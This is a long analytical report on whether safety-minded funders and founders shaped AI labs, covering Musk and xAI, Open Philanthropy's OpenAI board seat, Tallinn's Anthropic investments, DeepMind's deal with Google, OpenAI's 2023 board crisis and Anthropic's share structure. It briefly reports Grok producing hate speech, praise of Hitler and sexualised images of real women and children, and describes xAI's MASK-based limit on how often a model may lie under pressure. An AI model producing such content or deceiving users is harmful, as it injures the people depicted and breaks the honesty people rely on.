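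xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025, missed its own deadline for the final version in May, and produced one in August. In between, in July, it released Grok 4 without the customary report on its safety tests, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly. The August framework set limits on how often a model may answer dangerous questions about weapons. For loss of control, one of its main standards was that a model should lie less than half the time on a test called MASK, which measures whether a model will contradict what it believes when put under pressure. That is a strikingly lax limit, and a model could pass by being honest most of the time while still being dangerous to deploy.

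xAI's best-known failures involved its chatbot, Grok. In May 2025 Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to its instructions. In July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Around the turn of 2026 users got it to produce sexualised images of real women, and some of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. xAI restricted the feature after regulators in several countries intervened.

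These incidents bear on extinction risk because a company that can't stop an employee from rewriting its chatbot's instructions without approval would struggle to control anything more dangerous. None of them came close to threatening extinction, and other labs have had serious incidents too. But Musk had the authority to require better tests and tighter access, and commercial pressure doesn't explain why a lab would guard those instructions so poorly.

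Musk doesn't seem to follow the details closely. *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* reports that he admitted not knowing what "safety cards" were, though xAI issues them. But labs usually call them model cards or system cards, names he might have recognised. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI researcher who testified about OpenAI's lapses, conceded under questioning that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

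In September 2026, after Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to control its pace, Musk posted "Dario is right", the news agency ANI reported. Altman also agreed, and pledged that OpenAI would match Amodei's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but Musk's post made no commitment for xAI. The post is consistent with his warnings since 2014, and also with the interests of xAI, whose models trailed those of the leading labs.

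### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, and the trial opened in Oakland, California, on 28 April 2026. He claimed they had broken a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit into a business, and had enriched themselves unjustly. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, and that Musk was suing because he had failed to get control of it and now owned a competitor.

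Musk told the jury that he could have started OpenAI as a for-profit company and chose not to. Quartz (2026) reports that he would have accepted a small for-profit arm "as long as the tail didn't wag the dog". But in November 2015, before OpenAI was announced, he wrote in an email that it would probably be better to have an ordinary corporation with a nonprofit alongside, and in 2017 he tried to gain majority ownership of such a corporation. He may have feared AI all along, but he does not seem to have considered nonprofit ownership essential to making it safe.

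The jury heard more about control than about safety. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist whom Musk's lawyers paid $5,000 an hour to testify, warned that whichever company first built artificial general intelligence would have a very big advantage. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* also reports him as saying that the winner-take-all struggle was itself a threat to humanity. That criticism applies to Musk's company as much as to Altman's. Campbell gave more specific evidence about safety practice. Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board reviewed it. She did not think the model very risky, but she thought OpenAI needed to show that it followed its own procedures.

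Musk asked for as much as $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and an end to OpenAI's for-profit structure. He wanted the damages to go to OpenAI's charitable arm, not to him. That supports his claim to be defending a charity, but weakening OpenAI would have helped xAI no matter who received the money.

On 18 May, after about two hours of deliberation, the jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the advisory jury's finding and dismissed the claims. The jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The cut-off dates for the three claims fell between August 2021 and August 2022, and the jurors decided that any harm to Musk had come earlier (International Business Times, 2026, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*). His delay is weak evidence about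 his motives. He had known since 2019 that OpenAI had a for-profit arm, and he sued only after ChatGPT had made OpenAI rich and he had founded a rival. But Microsoft's $10 billion investment, which he says he questioned Altman about in late 2022, also gave an honest donor more reason to object.

Musk promised to appeal, calling the verdict a precedent "to loot charities". The judge thought an appeal would be difficult, because the date by which Musk should have sued was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. In July, International Business Times still described the appeal as something Musk had vowed to do. By then xAI was appealing to the same court, the Ninth Circuit, in a separate case. According to Blumberg's *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*, xAI had accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets, and a judge had dismissed the case twice.

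### Did any lab act more safely because of him?

The safety measure most likely to owe something to Musk is a rule that Altman promised him on 20 November 2015. Altman wrote that OpenAI's bylaws would require the board's consent before the lab released any technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and asked whether that worked for Musk. In the reply that OpenAI published, Musk objected to the lab's ties with Altman's startup incubator and to its legal structure, but didn't mention the safety rule. Altman may have included the rule to win Musk over. Even if he did, Musk's influence would have reduced risk only if the board later used the rule to hold back a release that managers wanted, and no such case is known from Musk's time at OpenAI.

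Brockman's email of 31 January 2018 is a weaker sign of Musk's influence. He promised Musk "increasing effort" on safety rather than "the fig leaf you've noted in other institutions", so Musk had evidently complained that other labs' safety work was for show. But Brockman was trying to keep a major donor, and Musk resigned three weeks later, too soon to check whether Brockman kept the promise.

Musk testified that he also warned President Obama in 2015, and talked about AI safety to "anyone and everyone". None of the people he named is known to have delayed a model, paid for more tests or changed a release because of his warnings.

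His effect on the number of frontier labs is much easier to see. OpenAI might have existed without him, but with less money and prestige, and perhaps without Sutskever, whom Google had been offering a great deal to stay. Anthropic might not exist without OpenAI, and Musk founded xAI himself. If these labs have done more to speed up AI than to make it safer, he may have raised the risk he was warning about, however sincere he was.

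Musk's departure probably mattered less than either side claimed in court. Altman testified that Musk had abandoned OpenAI and put it in a very difficult position, and Microsoft invested the following year. But as AM 870 The Answer's *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (2026) recounts, the cost of computing had already narrowed OpenAI's choices, and Musk said OpenAI needed "billions per year". It would have had to find an outside investor or become part of Tesla even if Musk had stayed.

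Musk did lose his say in OpenAI's decisions when he left. In January 2018 he had told his co-founders that unless they fixed things to his satisfaction, his involvement would "drop to near zero". If he had accepted a smaller role, he could have voted on the 2019 deal with Microsoft, asked to see safety tests, and raised his objections at board meetings instead of in court five years later.

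## What did safety-minded funders obtain from the labs they backed?

Elon Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, but Holden Karnofsky stayed until 2021. Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy, which gives away money for Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and he had joined the board in 2017 as part of the organization's $30 million grant to OpenAI. His time there is a better test of what a patient funder can obtain, because he settled for one vote and regular conversations, while Musk had wanted control.

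### The terms of Open Philanthropy's grant

OpenAI had first asked for money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed $10 million a year for three years, which OpenAI could spend as it liked, and a board seat for Karnofsky, who would oversee safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". This arrangement may have been wise, because a lab that receives $10 million for safety research can cut its own safety budget by the same amount, and a director can ask about everything the lab does. But it is much harder for a funder to check whether a director made a difference than to check how a lab spent a restricted grant.

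Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He expected to argue for alignment research where promising work existed, for careful study of future policy problems, and for good basic research. OpenAI could have done all of this without giving up much, and he did not propose any test for models to pass before release. Open Philanthropy thought it was very hard to plan ten years ahead and wanted to be close to a leading lab when something important happened. That is a reasonable strategy, but it left few specific requests that a later reviewer could compare with what OpenAI did.

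Open Philanthropy planned an informal review each year and a deeper one after three years. In the deeper review, it would ask whether OpenAI appeared to be reducing the risks of AI, "and/or" whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping it to do so. OpenAI could therefore have passed the review even if Karnofsky had changed nothing.

Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties gave Karnofsky better sources inside OpenAI than most directors have at the companies they oversee. But Open Philanthropy had relied heavily on its technical advisers, two of whom worked at OpenAI, when it picked OpenAI and DeepMind as the two labs most worth getting close to. The ties don't show that the advice was wrong, though a funder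 with no friends at the lab might have bargained harder.

Those ties later led Karnofsky to leave OpenAI's board. Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped to found Anthropic, which gave him a conflict of interest. According to *Helen Toner on the OpenAI coup*, a newspaper interview, he invited Toner, a former colleague, to join the board in 2021. Several people who followed the grant believed, without being certain, that OpenAI had no duty to keep a seat for Open Philanthropy after he left. If they were right, Open Philanthropy's formal say depended on whether Karnofsky's personal circumstances allowed him to stay on the board.

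### What did Karnofsky change?

OpenAI moved closer to Open Philanthropy's views on one important question before Karnofsky joined its board. At its launch, OpenAI had stressed the value of distributing AI widely. Open Philanthropy worried that some breakthroughs might have to stay secret, but by the time it announced the grant, it was no longer aware of any clear disagreement. Someone comparing OpenAI in 2015 with OpenAI in 2020 could easily credit Karnofsky with that change.

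Moskovitz defended the grant in an online discussion. He wrote that it is "pretty tough in board dynamics generally to clearly establish counterfactual influence", and that he was not sure what people could say publicly for legal reasons. He said Karnofsky made room for concerns about safety and governance, and encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them. Moskovitz did not name a decision that these efforts changed. He is right that boards are hard to judge from outside, but one could say the same in defense of a director who achieved nothing.

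Another participant in the discussion remembered hearing from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, that the seat had led to positive changes she could not describe because of a non-disclosure agreement. The claim may be true, but it is second-hand and comes from someone who worked for the funder. Without a date or a decision, outsiders can't check whether OpenAI would have made the changes anyway, so the claim is only weak evidence of the seat's influence.

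Karnofsky told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the seat was meant to help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early time. He accepted that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare, but thought OpenAI had also done good things and set some important precedents. One possible example is OpenAI's decision in 2019 to withhold the largest version of its language model GPT-2 for about nine months, citing the danger of misuse. Karnofsky was on the board at the time. But according to Karen Hao, Amodei, who co-led the team behind GPT-2, already favoured delaying releases, so his views alone could explain the decision.

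Karnofsky was still on the board the following year, when OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3. His seat and his close ties to Amodei did not prevent the release, though he may have thought it was fine, or the question may never have reached the directors.

Some people credited the grant with OpenAI's 2023 promise to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to alignment over four years. One forum user thought this promise alone had justified the board seat, but Karnofsky had left the board two years earlier. Another user pointed out that computing power for training had been growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate it would grow about 311-fold in four years, and 20% of the 2023 amount would be about 0.06% of the 2027 amount. The promise might still have been valuable in 2023, but no public evidence connects it to a request from Karnofsky.

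### Did the grant make OpenAI look safe?

Ben Hoffman, a blogger who often wrote about Open Philanthropy, objected to the grant within weeks. Donors had pledged $1 billion to OpenAI, so the $30 million was only 3% of its expected funds. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) argued that if the money hardly mattered to OpenAI, OpenAI must have been getting something else, most obviously approval from the main funder of AI safety work. Others thought a board seat at that price was a bargain. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

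Hoffman's readers offered other explanations. OpenAI might have wanted Karnofsky's advice and charged for the board seat only to make it easier to turn other organisations away. One reader asked for evidence that OpenAI needed anyone's approval, given its famous founders and its success in hiring. Another could not think of anyone who had concluded from the grant that OpenAI must be serious about safety. Hoffman replied that he was worried about newcomers a year later, who would see that Open Philanthropy funded both OpenAI and the other AI safety groups, and that those groups had not spoken out clearly about OpenAI's problems, and would take this for a consensus.

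The most damaging reply came from a reader named Kelsey, who noted that pledges are not cash and that $30 million could be a large share of what OpenAI actually had. She seems to have been right. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, which implies a total of about $32 million. Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year would have covered nearly a third of that. OpenAI later put its donations from people other than Musk at a little over $90 million, so the grant may have been about a third of those too. OpenAI therefore had a good financial reason to offer a board seat, whether or not it also wanted approval.

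But Hoffman also argued that if the grant was large enough to matter, Open Philanthropy was helping to expand a lab that he thought was making AI more dangerous. His dilemma is strong, though he overstates it, because a funder can accept some harm from a lab's growth if it expects its influence to reduce risk by more. Whether Open Philanthropy reduced more risk than it added depends on influence that nobody has been able to document.

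Later critics added that the grant encouraged people worried about AI to take jobs at OpenAI. This is plausible, since Open Philanthropy was the most prominent funder in the field and its director sat on OpenAI's board. But the grant's influence is hard to separate from that of other attractions, such as high pay, excellent colleagues and the chance to work on the best models. One critic estimated that the $30 million could instead have funded an independent research group the size of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for about a decade, at the institute's 2017 budget.

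### Would OpenAI have found the money elsewhere?

Moskovitz puts the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". That is surely right, since OpenAI was already more than a year old when the grant was made. After rereading messages from the time and talking to Karnofsky, he concluded that without the grant OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner and created its for-profit company before 2019. Its other donors might also have given more. He remembers Sam Altman's attitude as friendly and inviting, with no pressure to accept. He hopes that taking part slowed OpenAI down, and doubts that it sped the lab up.

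One of his critics compared research at the frontier to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract a huge investment. For a lab that can afford 100 draws, another $30 million raises the chance of at least one success from 63% to 73%. For a lab that can afford 500, the same $30 million raises it only from 99.3% to 99.5%. So the grant could have mattered a lot, but only if OpenAI was short of money.

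Moskovitz thought this was a bad analogy. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI research company, and had seen investors fund it because they liked its story and its smaller achievements along the way. A lab that ran out of cash would have needed only $30 million to keep going, not $1 billion, and he thought OpenAI could have drawn on its original donors' pledges.

The pledges are the weakest part of Moskovitz's case. Musk, who had promised to make up any shortfall, was threatening to stop his funding only six months after Open Philanthropy announced its grant. Donors gave about $135 million in all, much closer to 100 draws than to 1,000. Moskovitz's argument about new investors is stronger, because OpenAI had well-known researchers and its founders had already decided in the summer of 2017 that they needed far more than donors would give.

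At OpenAI's 2017 rate of spending, the $30 million grant would have lasted slightly less than a year. It therefore most likely kept OpenAI a pure nonprofit for some months longer. Whether that slowed AI development depends on how quickly a for-profit OpenAI would have raised money in, say, 2018, before GPT-2 drew attention.

### Jaan Tallinn at DeepMind and Anthropic

Jaan Tallinn knew the people he hoped to influence long before they ran labs. In 2011 he discussed AI risk by phone with Karnofsky and Amodei and told them that he put his chance of dying in an AI-caused catastrophe in double digits, according to ERR's *WSJ kirjutab Jaan Tallinna teekonnast tehisintellekti ohtude eest hoiatamisel*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal profile. CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo* repeats his remark to an Estonian newspaper that he invests in AI companies simply so that he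 can be present and talk to people. He has certainly achieved that modest aim.

Tallinn missed DeepMind's first funding round but invested in the next two, and by his own account ended up with about 1% of the company, along with his board seat. A 1% owner could not have stopped Google from buying DeepMind in 2014. The safety council that came with the sale is the most plausible example of his influence, but DeepMind's founders asked for it themselves, and whether Tallinn had any part in their request is not public. He still respects Demis Hassabis, whom he has known since about 2011, but said on the podcast Manifold in 2026 that much of Hassabis's effort must go into navigating Google's internal politics. So even if a friend persuades Hassabis, several other people may still have to agree.

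Tallinn had access to OpenAI without investing in it, according to Semafor. He offered to support its safety research and regularly met Amodei and others there. When he heard that Amodei was leaving to start a company, Tallinn contacted him at once, and in 2021 he led the new company Anthropic's $124 million first funding round.

Tallinn led Anthropic's first round but supplied less than half of the money, going by a Forbes estimate, cited by CzechCrunch, that he put about $60 million into the company over two rounds. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, put tens of millions of dollars into the same round, according to The Straits Times' *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt’s 1% Anthropic stake* (2026). Schmidt's investment supports Tallinn's view that Anthropic could have raised the money without him. It also means that Tallinn did not keep the first round entirely in the hands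 of investors from the AI safety movement.

Tallinn argued for putting Luke Muehlhauser on Anthropic's board instead of joining it himself. Muehlhauser had once run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and then worked at Open Philanthropy. Tallinn told Semafor that he wanted "a good representative of the things that I'm worried about". Muehlhauser was probably a sensible choice, since he knew the research and, unlike Tallinn, did not have to follow the company from Estonia. But the board's meetings are private, so outsiders can't tell whether Muehlhauser ever changed a decision, or whether the founders would have chosen someone similar without Tallinn's advice.

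By April 2023 Tallinn thought his approach had not worked. "Plan A failed," he told Semafor, complaining that lab leaders were concerned in private but avoided any public step that would address the problem. In the same interview he called Anthropic far more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen. He had picked the company he considered most careful, and had found that even it would not do what he thought necessary.

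Tallinn's best example of Anthropic's caution was that it could have released its chatbot, Claude, much earlier but waited to deal with safety concerns. Anthropic probably lost customers and publicity by waiting, so this is the kind of decision a worried investor would hope to bring about. Tallinn did not say that he had asked for it. The founders had left OpenAI partly over safety and could have decided on their own to wait.

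Tallinn may still have helped by not pressing for quick profits. An investor who wanted them might have pressed Anthropic to release Claude at once, and the founders had chosen backers like Tallinn to avoid that pressure. An investor who helps in this way makes no request, so the ordinary test of influence would miss it. To give Tallinn credit, one would have to know that other investors in his place would have demanded a release and that the founders would have given in, and nobody has shown either.

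Anthropic's next costly delay came in 2026, when it held back its Mythos model from general release. Steve Hsu, the host of Manifold, asked Tallinn whether he had played a role. "Not directly," Tallinn replied. He said that the board had grown, that each stakeholder had "less and less voice", and that events moved too fast to follow easily without living nearby. Hsu had also said, citing an AI, that Tallinn had a permanent observer seat on the board. Tallinn didn't comment on that. If he does have the seat, he evidently doesn't find it enough to keep up with events.

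This is unusually good evidence because Tallinn had good reason to claim some credit. He welcomed the delay, and a role in it would have helped justify an investment he had been criticised for over many years. Instead he called the delay the first serious counterexample to his view that the companies will not regulate themselves, which suggests that he no longer puts much weight on the earlier delay to Claude. Until then, he said, the labs had not had "much free will" because they had to release the best model they could as quickly as possible.

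Tallinn has also lost most of his formal power. He told Äripäev (*Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini*, 2025) that several funding rounds had considerably diluted his firm's holding. CzechCrunch reports that the latest Forbes estimate puts the holding at 1.15% of Anthropic, worth $15.6 billion at the $83 share price of November 2026. Even if all those shares carry votes, he would have only a little over 1% of the total, while the founders jointly have 50.1%. The investment made him a fortune, although NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* repeats a claim by people familiar with it that he never expected it to be profitable.

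Tallinn now puts more of his effort into building public demand for rules. He has given about $170 million to AI safety, according to ERR's account of his published donations. He guesses that the world spends about $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure and at most $1 billion on making AI safe, so even a very generous donor can't do much to close the gap. In a September 2026 statement, he said that "we" are taking part in a race to build technology that could destroy humanity, and that includes him, because he owns part of one of the competing labs.

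### Sam Bankman-Fried's shares

Tallinn's second investment in Anthropic was part of a much larger round in 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried's companies, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its sister firm Alameda Research, supplied about $500 million of the $580 million. Bankman-Fried said he was also worried about AI, but his shares carried no votes. FTX collapsed that November, about seven months after the round, so he had little time to influence anyone informally. No change in Anthropic's safety practice is publicly attributed to him.

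Bankman-Fried's money was also harder to replace than Tallinn's. In the earlier example, an investor's money added 0.5 percentage points of extinction risk if nobody else would have supplied it. If others would have supplied half of Bankman-Fried's money, he added 0.25 points on the same assumptions, and his influence did not reduce that risk.

Bankman-Fried did leave the founders in charge by accepting shares without votes. A venture capital firm that put in $500 million would probably have wanted a director, and perhaps a faster release of Claude. But any investor who accepted the same terms would have done as much good, whether or not he had ever thought about extinction, and Google later accepted a large stake without votes too. The shares also didn't stay with an owner worried about extinction, because FTX's bankruptcy estate sold them to other investors in 2024 to raise money for its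 creditors.

### Demis Hassabis's investment in a rival

In May 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Hassabis had been an early investor in Anthropic. He invested personally, separately from the billions that Google put in, and the size of his stake is unknown. Semafor's *AI industry’s tight-knit leadership class reinforced* presented the news as further evidence that power over AI is concentrated among very few people. It also repeated the Financial Times' report that Amodei regards Hassabis as a role model.

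The investment is weak evidence that Hassabis wanted to make Anthropic safer. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek account of the Financial Times report, lists several other young companies he has backed, including two founded by former DeepMind colleagues. He seems to like investing in talented people he knows. The article also quotes Matt Clifford, a longtime associate, as saying that Hassabis has enormous soft power inside Google and beyond it. Hassabis might well have some of that power at Anthropic because Amodei admires him, but he would have it even if he owned no shares.

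Tallinn noted on Manifold that at Davos in January 2026 both men called for some kind of slowdown. Nothing public suggests that Hassabis's shares influenced this, and both had been warning about AI for years.

A stake in a rival could still make caution slightly easier. If Google DeepMind delayed a model and lost customers to Anthropic, Hassabis would recover a little of his own loss through his Anthropic shares. Whether this could affect a decision depends on how much he owns and whether he has kept it. Google owns about 14% of Anthropic, so it would have the same incentive on a far larger scale even if Hassabis had never invested.

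## Does formal power hold when leaders disagree?

Jaan Tallinn could ask Anthropic's founders to delay a model, but he couldn't force them to. A formal right is supposed to provide that power. DeepMind's founders asked Google for one when they sold their company, OpenAI's directors had one in 2023, and Anthropic's founders wrote one into their company's structure. Such a right changes nothing while everyone agrees, so its value depends on what happens when the people who hold it and the people who run the lab disagree.

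### DeepMind's agreement with Google

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, reportedly for about £400 million. The Information, a technology news site, reported at the time that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board as part of the deal. According to Time, DeepMind's leaders also got Google to promise never to use their technology for military or surveillance purposes.

In 2019, the journalist Hal Hodson reported in The Economist's magazine 1843 that Google and DeepMind had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale. Under the agreement, the ethics board would control any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built. A source told Hodson that all three of DeepMind's founders sat on the board, but Google never published a list of members.

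Remarkably, Google agreed to give up control of the most valuable thing it might get from buying DeepMind for hundreds of millions of pounds. But the agreement covered a technology that did not exist, so for years the founders had nothing to enforce, and the two sides could later have argued about whether a given system qualified. Google also owned DeepMind outright and paid its staff, so if it had ignored the agreement, the founders would probably have had to sue their own employer.

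The board's only known meeting took place at SpaceX in 2015, and Elon Musk reportedly thought it was worthless. By the end of that year he had co-founded OpenAI, which gave Google an obvious reason not to discuss DeepMind's research with him again.

According to a May 2021 Wall Street Journal report, DeepMind's founders then negotiated with Google for years over a more independent legal structure, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. One idea was a company limited by guarantee, a British form without shareholders that many charities use. DeepMind's leaders told staff about the plan at a retreat in Scotland in 2017. In April 2021 they told staff that Google had ended the talks. A council made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work instead.

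DeepMind had little to bargain with. It lost about £477 million in 2019, and Google wrote off about £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt that year. An independent DeepMind would have needed either Google to keep funding a lab it no longer controlled or someone else to cover such losses and supply computing power. The founders could have threatened to resign, but they would have left their research and computers behind. They might have found another backer, since Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, but a backer investing that much would also have wanted some control.

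In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and put Demis Hassabis in charge of both. He gained researchers and chips, but DeepMind lost much of its remaining independence.

The promise about military use did not last either. Time reported that nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter in May 2024 asking Google to end its military contracts. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons, and Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, arguing that democracies should lead in AI. He may sincerely have changed his mind. But Google had made the promise to DeepMind's leaders, and once the most senior of them stopped insisting on it, the staff who still cared had no right to enforce it.

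### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's directors had a much stronger legal position in 2023 than DeepMind's founders did. A nonprofit controlled the company that sold ChatGPT. A majority of the nonprofit's six directors could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and no shareholder could outvote them. Altman cited this as a safeguard in June 2023, telling Bloomberg, "The board can fire me, I think that's important."

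The board consisted of Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and three people who did not work at OpenAI: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a policy researcher whom Holden Karnofsky had invited to join. In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever said he had written a 52-page memo for the three outsiders, accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared that Altman would suppress the complaints. Much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and he had not checked all of it with the other people involved.

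On Friday 17 November 2023, the four directors other than Altman and Brockman dismissed Altman by video call. Publicly, they said only that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this made it hard for them to do their job. They made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chair, who resigned the same day. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, heard the news minutes before the public did.

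On Saturday OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that Altman's dismissal was not a response to wrongdoing or to the company's financial, safety or security practices. Investors pressed the board to take him back. One of them, Thrive Capital, had been preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman was popular with employees, and many of them also stood to lose a lot of money because his dismissal put that sale in doubt.

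On Sunday the directors replaced Murati, who by then wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video site Twitch. Hours later Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory at Microsoft. By the end of Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman unless the board resigned. The letter said Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone. Sutskever also signed it and said he regretted what he had done.

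Late on Tuesday the directors agreed to reinstate Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined. Altman accepted an independent inquiry and gave up his board seat, but got it back the following March.

Microsoft had no seat or vote on OpenAI's board at the time, but it had a licence to OpenAI's technology and supplied the computers OpenAI ran on. Nadella told the podcaster Kara Swisher that Monday that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have the people, we have the compute, we have the data". Business Insider later reported that many OpenAI employees had not wanted to work for Microsoft. If so, their threat to move there was partly a bluff, but the directors could not safely test it because they might have been left in control of a company with almost no employees.

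### Did the OpenAI board lose because it handled things badly?

The directors made their position worse by explaining so little. Toner gave a fuller account in 2024. She said the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about safety processes several times. If staff had heard this on the Friday, some might have hesitated to sign.

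Rosie Campbell's testimony at the 2026 trial supports part of the board's complaint. She said that Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's safety review. The journalist Keach Hagey reports in her 2025 book on Altman that a director heard about this release from an employee, just after a long board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Directors who learn about a skipped safety review by chance have good reason to question whether they are being kept informed.

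Sutskever testified that the process was rushed and the board inexperienced. He said he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about the dismissal. He seriously misjudged people he worked with every day. Toner has said the directors acted quickly and told almost nobody because they thought Altman would undermine them if he found out. Secrecy helped them dismiss him but left them without allies afterwards.

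A law firm that examined Altman's dismissal concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Although the directors failed to keep Altman out, the lawyers found that they had acted within their broad discretion in dismissing him. They also found that his conduct did not require his removal.

The board might have won if it had kept Murati on its side, published its evidence and spoken to Microsoft first. The case is also an imperfect guide to what would happen if a board stopped a dangerous release, because employees may be less willing to resign over a delayed launch than over their boss's dismissal. But if a chief executive refused to stop the release, the board's main sanction would be to dismiss him, which would create the same problem.

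### OpenAI's structure since October 2025

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. When the change took effect, the foundation owned about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%. The foundation has special rights to appoint and remove all of the company's directors, so its control doesn't depend on the size of its stake.

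The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to halt a release, even if the release is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the committee when the new structure began. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained these commitments before they agreed not to oppose the reorganisation. This improves on DeepMind's agreement, because a state official can go to court without working for OpenAI or needing its money. But an attorney general would probably take much longer to act than OpenAI would take to launch a product.

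The foundation is less independent of the company than the structure suggests. At the start, Altman and every other member of the foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so the directors were mostly supervising themselves. Kolter could attend the company's board meetings as an observer. The foundation's wealth is also largely in OpenAI shares, so halting a release could reduce the money it has for charitable work. At the company's $852 billion valuation, a 26% stake would be worth about $220 billion.

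In 2026 Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board. He had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later became one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. He left the trust in 2024 for the US government's AI Safety Institute. Few directors of any company know as much about how an AI system might escape control. He should be able to tell when managers' answers about a safety test don't make sense, which Toner and McCauley, as outsiders to the field, could not always do.

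His appointment still gives him only one vote, and OpenAI gave up little by granting it. He could change a release decision by persuading his colleagues, or by threatening to resign and explain why in public. The threat would carry more weight from him than from most directors, because his work has the respect of many researchers OpenAI wants to keep.

### Who elects Anthropic's directors?

Anthropic's arrangement is now in effect. The company's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Financial Express found that the amended prospectus, filed on 2 November, kept the October original's division of control between the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

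The October prospectus created five classes of shares, three of which carry no claim on profits:

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General shareholder matters; 49.9% of the vote between them |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | General shareholder matters; 50.1% of the vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | The election and removal of most directors |
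| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it |

The trust and the founders can together choose all seven board members. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the trust's one share elects four of them. Shareholders elect the other three, and the founders' 50.1% is enough to decide the result.

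Before the listing, investors had a seat too. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) pieced together who had elected each director on the board in early October. Holders of common shares had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and holders of voting preferred shares, the kind that venture investors usually buy, had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Its fourth seat was empty because Jay Kreps had resigned in May. The chief executive broke tied votes, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest.

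The vacancy mattered because four directors chosen by the trust would have outnumbered the others, but three only matched them, and Amodei would have broken a tie.

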